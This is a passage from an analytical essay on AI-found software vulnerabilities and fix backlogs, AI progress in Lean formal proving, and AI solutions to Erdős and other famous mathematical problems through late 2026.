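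Still, the two Anthropic programmes and Patch the Planet had more than 6,000 reports without a fix in November 2026. Pesoli and colleagues explain why cheaper searching does little to clear such a pile. They divide the cost of a fix into stages and add them up. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model produces a possible flaw for $10, that checking it takes a person an hour at $100, and that three in ten prove real. Each real flaw then needs three more hours to write, review and release a fix. The cost per fixed flaw is:

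($10 + $100)/0.3 + $300 = $667

If the model becomes ten times cheaper, the cost per fixed flaw falls only to $637. Automating the check or the fix would save far more.

Reported flaws that remain unfixed also make it harder to tell whether the supply is shrinking. The next model to scan the code will find them again, so its count may be high even if it finds few new ones. And since developers often publish a CVE record only when a fix is ready, the monthly total of records depends partly on how fast they fix flaws. That total could keep rising after searchers start to find less.

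Developers with enough staff seem to be keeping up. In a sample of reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 cases. Chrome's team fixed reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days in 2026, faster than it fixed other outside reports.

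AI may also help fix bugs. In the latest version of the Linux kernel, BPF, the part that runs small programs supplied by users, received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

### Will the surge pass?

Others besides Holley expect the surge to end. In August 2026 Heather Adkins, who works on security at Google, posted a sketch of a wave of vulnerabilities that rises and then passes. Some kernel maintainers said at their annual summit that they expect the number of reports to drop once AI has gone through the existing code, the news site LWN reported in October. Torvalds calls the current surge "short-term pain".

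Lbath and colleagues point out that these forecasts assume vulnerabilities are sparse. They also describe a scenario in which the surge peaks when the practitioners expect and then halves every 10 to 24 months, a range based on what happened after earlier advances in fuzzing and auditing. At that pace, AI discoveries would fall to a quarter of their peak in 20 months to four years. The scenario illustrates the optimists' view but provides no independent evidence for it.

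Gaynor argues that a team can't escape the surge of reports by fixing one bug at a time, because the reports take up all its time and it never gets to the larger changes that would prevent the next thousand bugs. Gaynor would rather let some individual fixes wait a little longer while the team makes those changes. Gaynor considers a vulnerability in finished code useful mainly as proof of a gap in the developers' tools and methods. In April, Stenberg thought curl was not close to zero bugs, and he did not claim to know whether it would ever get there.

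The two sides disagree less than it seems. If developers fix flaws faster than they add them, even one at a time, the old flaws will run out. But developers will keep adding new ones at the same rate, so the work never ends, and a team that adds flaws faster than it fixes them will fall further behind. Searching helps clear the old flaws, and Gaynor's changes slow the arrival of new ones. Holley has in mind a browser with a large security team that controls its own code, while Gaynor has in mind teams that were overwhelmed before AI arrived.

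If the optimists are right, the number of vulnerabilities found will peak at different times in different projects. Finds in Firefox and Chrome may already be falling when a small company first scans its accounting software, or when someone first looks closely at the firmware of a ten-year-old router. Total finds across all software could therefore keep rising for years after AI has few vulnerabilities left to find in the best-defended programs.

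## How fast models have improved at formal proof

Progress in formal proof is easier to measure than progress in finding vulnerabilities, because Lean checks every attempt by the same rules and nobody has to decide how serious a result is. In 2021 a language model could prove about a quarter of the problems in a test set that ranged from school exercises to Olympiad questions. By August 2026 one system had proved every problem in a much harder set, and by the end of October teams of AI agents had translated two famously difficult proofs into Lean in full.

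### Propose, check, revise

A Lean proof looks like a short computer program. This one proves that if a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1:

```
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces two real numbers, an assumption called h, and the claim. The second line is the proof. `nlinarith` is a tactic, a command that makes Lean search for a certain kind of argument, here one that combines inequalities. The brackets supply the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Expanding the square gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab. The left side is 2, so ab ≤ 1.

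The problem comes from miniF2F, a test set introduced by Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), who found that `nlinarith` fails on this problem without a hint. A model that tries `nlinarith` without the hint gets back an error message and the unproved goal. If it then adds the fact about (a − b)² and resubmits the proof, Lean accepts it. In a longer proof, the error often shows which step failed, as Groupe Calcul (2026) notes, so the model can keep the steps that worked.

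This cycle is only as reliable as Lean. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean accept a proof that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used the bug to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. The bug was in native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and trusts the result. Lean's developers fixed part of it within about three hours and the rest within five days. Proofs that use the shortcut depend on an extra axiom, so anyone can detect them by listing a proof's axioms.

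### Three different tasks

Reports of AI "doing mathematics" can refer to three tasks. In formal proving, a person has already written the statement in Lean, and the model has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In formalisation, a proof exists on paper, and the model translates it into Lean, along with all the definitions and earlier results it uses. In the third task, the model answers in ordinary language, and the answer is checked by a person or against an answer key.

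Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, tested systems that had to read each miniF2F problem in English, translate it into Lean and then prove it. The best result was 40%, but much of the shortfall came from faults in the test, because the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems did not match. After the researchers corrected the mismatches, the best result was 70%.

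A formal proof also need not support the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI system can change an argument until Lean accepts it. They examined a result about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if the Lean statement expresses it correctly, but a mathematician who reads the written proof may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it does not measure how often models mistranslate ordinary papers.

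### From miniF2F to PutnamBench

The miniF2F benchmark has 488 problems, half of them reserved for testing. In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-f proved 24.6% of the test problems with one attempt at each and 29.2% with eight. A simple program that tried tactics from a fixed list, without a language model, proved 18%. In October 2025, *Ax-Prover* described miniF2F as saturated.

Its main successor, PutnamBench, draws on the Putnam Competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The median student usually scores two points or fewer out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence, a company that builds theorem provers. The test had 640 problems when Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues published it in *PutnamBench* (2024). They gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem, and it proved one in Lean. No other system they tried in Lean did better.

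That was in July 2024. By September 2025 a system called Hilbert had proved 462 problems, or 70% of a set that had grown to 660, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives the company's own results on a slightly larger version with 672 problems. Its system, Aleph, had proved 637 by 22 December 2025, 668 two weeks later, and all 672 by 25 August 2026. In the process, it found counterexamples to 15 of the statements, which were therefore false as written.

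The last problems were expensive. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists what Aleph had achieved by January under three spending limits:

| Limit per problem | Problems proved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | $23 |
| $400 | 637 | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 | $68 |

If each average covers all the problems proved up to that point, the 137 problems added under the second limit cost about $170 each, and the next 31 about $360 each. The most expensive proof in the August results cost $1,469. PutnamBench has a fixed number of problems, and Aleph used them up much as repeated searches use up the bugs in a program. The number of problems it proved per dollar fell by a factor of about 15 between the first 500 problems and the last 31 of the January run, although nothing suggests that Aleph was getting worse.

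On harder tests, models still had a lot of room to improve. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance released in late 2025, proved 88% of PutnamBench and 80% of a set of graduate-level problems, but only 33% of a PhD-level set, according to Wizwand. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, May 2026) reported a system that proved 10 of 23 theorems of the kind PhD students face in qualifying exams. The best previous open-source system had proved eight.

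The public benchmark lean-eval consists of theorems that are hard to formalise but usually have a known proof on paper. ByteDance's prover led an early Lean ranking with 45 theorems, and Axiom Math's leads a later Lean ranking with 264. Anyone can propose new problems, so part of the increase may come from a larger test. For problems without known proofs, Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a benchmark launched in September 2026. Systems have a fixed budget to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all open a month earlier.

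### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, so models cannot have seen them in training. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and a separate system for geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2024).

In 2025 a start-up called Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six Math Olympiad problems, and ByteDance solved four during the contest, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. People first had to put the problems into a form these systems could use. A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for Lean users, noted that ByteDance's geometry solution came from a separate program and was apparently not a Lean proof.

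General models did just as well that year without Lean. Willison reported that Google's Gemini and an OpenAI model both solved the first five problems and scored 35, writing their proofs in ordinary language. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored the full 42 points, when 29 were enough for gold. The coding-tool company Cline (2026) adds that other groups reproduced the perfect score with different set-ups. The Olympiad is therefore no longer much use for comparing the best models, except on cost.

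### FrontierMath asks for answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of very hard maths problems, some of which take specialists days. Most ask for a final answer that a computer can check. A model can reach that answer by a sound proof, by calculation or by a lucky guess, so the test measures problem-solving better than it measures rigour. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes 300 problems in three tiers. A fourth tier adds 50 harder problems.

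When the benchmark launched in November 2024, every model scored below 2%. By October 2025, Epoch AI found, 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70%, however many tries they had. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The estimate may well have been right for the models it described, but it was out of date within a year because newer models solved problems that the older ones had almost no chance of solving.

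Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that all scores went up after a corrected version appeared in June 2026. But the errors cannot account for most of the change on the fourth tier, where scores rose from 13% for GPT-5 Pro in 2025 to about 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected problems. If the flaws were spread evenly across the tiers, a perfect model could have scored 58% on the original fourth-tier problems even if every flawed one had been impossible.

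Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the test and can see many of the problems. It has 28 of the 48 private problems in the fourth tier, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in these results that access helped.

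### What changed between systems

GPT-f proposed one step at a time. The software around it kept a tree of unfinished proofs, chose a promising one and had the model generate 16 possible next steps. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the search continued from the rest, for up to 128 rounds. The successful proofs on miniF2F averaged only 2.5 steps. Lean's tactics automated much of the reasoning. In Metamath, a proof assistant without tactics, a model of the same size proved only 1.3% of the problems.

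Later systems learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaProof tried to prove large numbers of formal statements, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the steps that had led to accepted proofs. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 in a similar way, but let the model use Lean and other tools while it worked.

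Another change was to split a proof into lemmas, smaller results that together imply the theorem. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If Lean checks each step separately and the model retries only the ones that fail, it needs about 20 single-step tries. The hard part is finding lemmas that are all true and that do imply the theorem.

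Aleph uses about 18 lemmas per proof. Axiom Math's prover repeatedly splits goals into smaller ones, according to ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025). For one problem in the December 2025 Putnam Competition, the prover wrote 1,333 lines containing 78 theorems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that it solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the days after. ZenML credits the system with a perfect score of 120, which includes those late solutions. The best human contestant scored 110.

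More recently, general models have caught up with specialised ones by using Lean as a tool. The January leaderboard shows an early sign of this, with a few rounds of feedback from Lean apparently helping as much as hundreds of attempts without it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, proved 47 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each. GPT-5 had no such training and proved 28 with a single attempt, in which it could consult Lean ten times. Ax-Prover also had one attempt, used about 100 tool calls on average and proved 91.

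Li and colleagues used a scaffold that needs no special training. One agent plans the proof, another checks the plan and a third writes the Lean code. When the code fails, the scaffold can revise the plan, which helps if the plan relies on a false lemma. The scaffold solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Smaller Claude models also worked in it on the few qualifying-exam theorems that the researchers tried.

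As with finding vulnerabilities, the gains came from both models and scaffolds. A company that improves its general model now improves its theorem prover as well, so formal proof no longer depends on a few specialised teams.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

A strong student can solve a contest problem in about an hour, whereas the proof of a major theorem may depend on thousands of earlier results, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the whole proof. Formalising such a proof tests whether AI agents can keep a long project organised, although they don't have to discover the main argument.

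People used to need years for this. The table compares two earlier projects by people with three by AI, using figures from Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, from 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, and from the two companies:

| Result | Who wrote the formal proof | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres | People | About 20 years of work in total | 500,000 |
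| Odd-order theorem on finite groups | 15 people | 6 years | |
| Four theorems used in the classification of finite simple groups | AI system from a team led by Tsinghua University | 7 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Whole classification of finite simple groups | Axiom Math's agents | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Comparing times is more informative than comparing lines of code, which exaggerates the difference because AI systems write long-winded proofs. When the company Math Inc. formalised a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions in March 2026, its system produced about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000.

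Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. By May 2024, people had formalised all but Fermat's on a well-known list of 100 theorems (University of Bonn, 2024). That year, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalise it, which mathematicians expected to take years.

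In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it between 7 and 17 August, using a general-purpose model that Anthropic has not released. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and produced about six billion tokens of output. The final proof has about 29,500 theorems, not counting roughly half a million small lemmas.

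Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) built at Columbia University. It maps all the statements and their dependencies, so each agent can see what still needs a proof. Other agents usually checked a new statement before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones.

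Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people played a small part in the work. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics or Lean, and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. The agents did, however, build on Lean's mathematical library and adapt 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. Buzzard has seen the result and says that it proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone.

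The agents also worked faster than they had planned. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening.

Lean's checks make a proof of this length possible. If an agent got each theorem right 99.9% of the time and nothing caught the errors, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, so errors take time to fix but don't accumulate. Most other kinds of long project have no comparable check, so AI's success here is weak evidence about how it would do on them.

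Formalising a theorem may not require a large budget. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) using three personal Claude subscriptions.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that the list is complete. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

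In November 2024 a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought that asking people to formalise the full theorem would be hopeless, and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI. By August 2026 the Tsinghua team had completed four important pieces, but one of its members thought the full theorem was still a very long way off. On 26 October Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the full theorem.

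Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents. They gave the agents a blueprint of the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors. The system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. People therefore seem to have had a larger part in this project than in Anthropic's, and the 24 days don't include any earlier preparation.

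The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. In 34 places the agents had to depart more seriously from the literature. The worst problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list of simple groups is complete. Specialists had used the theorem for 40 years, but Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that although it is true, its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion.

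Lean only checks the arguments it receives, so it could not repair the gap. Axiom Math worked out a new argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. They started from a theory Solomon developed in 1976, and the system proved a new theorem to complete the argument. Most of the rest of the project was translation, but this step required mathematics missing from the published proof.

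## Is mathematics running out of problems within reach?

To reduce the number of open problems, a model has to prove something new rather than formalise a known proof. The closest thing to a controlled record of such attempts comes from a public list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The questions range from minor to famous, and several groups have run AI on hundreds of them and reported how often it failed. Models solved easy problems first, but during 2026 newer models solved hard problems before the easy ones ran out.

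### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many of them in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). They were scattered across more than 1,000 papers when Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom hoped modern methods would clear up the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

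Some of the first AI solutions to Erdős problems repeated known results, and the new ones were modest. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333. He and a friend, Liam Price, believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in 1977. Problem 397 had appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In early January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier proof, but the question was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

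AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025. Much of this early help was finding forgotten answers, and Scientific American describes most of it as a souped-up literature search.

Terence Tao, who was active on the site, said the wins were so easy because many of the problems had never been studied systematically, so some had simple solutions that nobody had looked for. An AI system can try hundreds of problems with little effort, which makes it well suited to these neglected ones. The solutions tended to be simpler when AI did more of the work. In early 2026 Tao estimated that the tools of the time could solve only 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. With about 700 problems open, that is 7 to 14.

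If the models had not improved, they would soon have run out of those few problems. But by July, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted about 60 cases in which AI had worked essentially alone and nobody had found comparable earlier work. Some of these may not be complete solutions, but the total is far above Tao's estimate.

### How often models fail

Judging a model's success rate requires counting its failures as well as the problems it solved. Google DeepMind did so in January 2026, when it ran a system based on its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Experts evaluated the answers that passed an automatic screening and found that the system had resolved 13 problems. *From Solvers to Research* reports that five of the answers seemed to be new and the other eight were already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine. The success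 rate for new proofs was therefore below 1%, but that figure is uncertain because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

In May a separate DeepMind team tried the 353 Erdős statements that people had already translated into Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the team's best agent settled nine of them, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The nine statements belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved, since some of the statements covered only part of a problem or a variant of it.

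A smaller effort, Star Fleet Math, is one developer's system for running many copies of GPT-5.6 at once. It has proposed solutions to 27 of the 630 Erdős problems on its list, but to none of the 20 other problems. Those 20 include six Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The largest sweep came in October, when OpenAI published 372 sets of results from an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 research problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription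 service.

| Sweep in 2026 | Problems tried | New answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4 or 5 | 0.6–0.7% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| Star Fleet Math | 630 Erdős problems | 27 proposed | 4.3% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 problems in most areas of mathematics | About 234 claimed in full | 5.9% |

The share of problems solved rose, although with models of fixed ability it should have fallen as earlier searchers removed the easiest problems. The comparison is rough, because the lists, budgets and standards of checking differ, and OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems. Some of its results may also be wrong, since OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days. But 42% of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Those alone are about 4% of the 4,000 problems, which is still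 several times the share in January.

### The hardest Erdős problems

Bloom used to object to treating the Erdős list as a test of AI, partly because the problems vary so much in difficulty. He later chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark Epoch AI launched in September. From the 652 open problems, he took those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. They became 68 statements in Lean. In 2023, he had hoped to be left with a core of problems much like these.

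Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each statement, with a limit of $300 and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra settled two statements, and the other four models (two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable) settled none.

The researchers then let Astra try many of the problems again, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
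| 74, on colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Another seven problems had no completed repeat attempts. The problems varied in difficulty much as bugs in a program do. Astra solved two every time and three some of the time, while its average chance on the 56 others was probably below 2% per attempt. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost over $65,000 each. For one model on a fixed list, the number of solutions per dollar fell steeply once the easiest problems were solved.

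A newer model can still change which problems are easy. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, while the four other models each failed at both. If those four had each had a 50% chance of solving each problem, all eight attempts would have failed only 1 time in 256. So they were probably much less capable of solving these problems than Astra.

Problem 1 dates from 1931. The problem is to find n whole numbers such that no two subsets have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. Powers of two work. For example, the subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 different sums. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Bloom had not expected a simple answer to problems of this kind, though he warns that some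 may have one.

### Problems from mathematicians' own work

An old list can contain problems that are easy but forgotten, and problems whose answers are in a model's training data. The First Proof project avoids both by asking mathematicians for questions from their own research that they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten in February. According to The Stack, OpenAI said an internal model may have solved five of them, but its researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept poor records.

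The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves, with ten new problems each time and expert referees. By the count that First Proof (2026) gives, the results were:

| System | Second round | Third round (October) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, asked directly | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by academics | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

The OpenAI model was GPT-5.5 Pro in the second round and GPT-6 Astra in the third, and ProofCouncil also used OpenAI's models. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the second-round scores at 6 and 4 because it leaves out one problem. Each round had different problems, so a change of two could be luck. But every problem in the third round was solved by at least one system. Running ProofCouncil instead of Astra alone cost $1,852 more and produced two more solutions, so the last few problems were again by far the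 most expensive.

These problems matter for the forecast because mathematicians will keep producing them as long as they do research. Someone working towards a theorem needs many smaller results on the way, and AI can now prove many of them for a few dollars. But the test covers only questions that a person has already solved and whose solutions are short, at most 12 pages in the third round.

Cheaper models are much further behind the best models in mathematics than in security. A system based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. If cheaper models catch up, yield could keep rising after the best models level off, as in security.

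### Famous problems solved in 2026

After the easy wins of January, AI soon solved harder problems. In spring Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years without success, according to Physics World. Others had started by restating it in terms of probability, but the model worked with it as stated. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting" in Nature. A few weeks later OpenAI announced the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the leading journals "without any hesitation".

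Much more followed:

| Result | Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | 20 May | Points in a plane can form more pairs exactly one unit apart than Erdős conjectured in 1946 |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | July | A polynomial map can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole |
| Local smoothing conjecture proved | October | There is a limit to how sharply waves can focus, averaged over time |
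| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory proved | 26 October | The theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | 20 November | The zeros of a function that governs the primes all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood ones |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication settled | 24 November | Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method can do better |
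| Strongly polynomial linear programming | 24 November | An efficient method finds the best solution under linear constraints in a number of arithmetic steps that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture disproved | 24 November | In some high-dimensional polyhedra, every path along the edges between certain corners is very long |

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof with Claude. The other results are OpenAI's. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, calls the last two the big open problems of her field. Decades of work had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2, as Andreas Maier recalls in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent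 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Models have made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. All the zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they lie exactly on its centre line. On 11 August Anthropic announced that more than two thirds of them do, in a paper cited by *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). OpenAI's October release ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing slice.

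The October result implies that the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the limit would fall from about 10^14 to about 10^8.

Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November, without an ordinary paper. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians had checked it with several proof checkers by the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work. He began with an easier setting, then moved to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

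The forecast's third premise, that capability will not rise fast enough to reach the harder cases, was false for mathematics in 2026. In January models were solving minor questions by known methods. By November they were contributing to proofs that generations of specialists had sought. Tao's account was accurate for the models available in January, but anyone who concluded from it then that AI would soon run short of problems would have been wrong within months. The premise could still hold from 2027 on, but anyone who argues for it now needs to explain why the next class of problems will remain out of AI's reach despite the progress in 2026.

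### Are the wins selected?

Companies choose which results to announce. Tao calls the bias against reporting failures one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI succeeds, and the same post recommends an attempt to record failures. This bias affects even careful catalogues. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects claims about open problems from published papers, presents its table as evidence of the kinds of problems AI tackles, not as a definitive count.

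On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many others it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the number was around 500, which would make the success rate about 2%.

If the rumour is right, a company would have to pay for 50 attempts to get one result, which would greatly change an estimate of yield but hardly change an estimate of capability. The company could only select from problems its models had actually solved, and models from 2024 would almost certainly have solved none of the ten. OpenAI also answered part of the objection in its October release by publishing the number of problems it had tried. A success rate of 6 to 9% on research problems is low for someone choosing a tool, but very high if AI was supposed to be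 running out of open problems it could solve.

Selection could also make the solved problems look harder than they were. A famous problem may have a short answer that everyone missed, especially if the answer is a counterexample. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was quick to check, and most specialists care more about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so few had reason to try to disprove it.

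Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so AI's success does not depend mainly on finding overlooked counterexamples, which might run out fairly soon. Most of the famous results from October and November are general proofs. To settle the exponent of matrix multiplication, for instance, a model had to rule out every possible faster method, which one example cannot do.

Human help is harder to discount. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, and most companies have not published their prompts. Some of these results may therefore measure what an expert can do with AI rather than what AI can do alone. FrontierMath Erdős and the later rounds of First Proof exclude such help. Their results are less spectacular, but newer models still solved problems that older ones could not.

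Hard problems also remain. The Riemann hypothesis was still open in mid-November. The Yang–Mills result is only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. This could mean that models have reached a limit or that they have not got to it yet, and a month is too short to tell which.

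### New problems and chain reactions

The number of open problems on Bloom's list has fallen surprisingly little. Google DeepMind drew 700 open problems from the list in January 2026, and in August it still had 652 open problems. One reason is that Bloom keeps adding problems, and the full list grew from nearly 1,000 in August 2025 to 1,217 a year later. Erdős posed most of the added problems decades ago, so they resemble old code being scanned for the first time.

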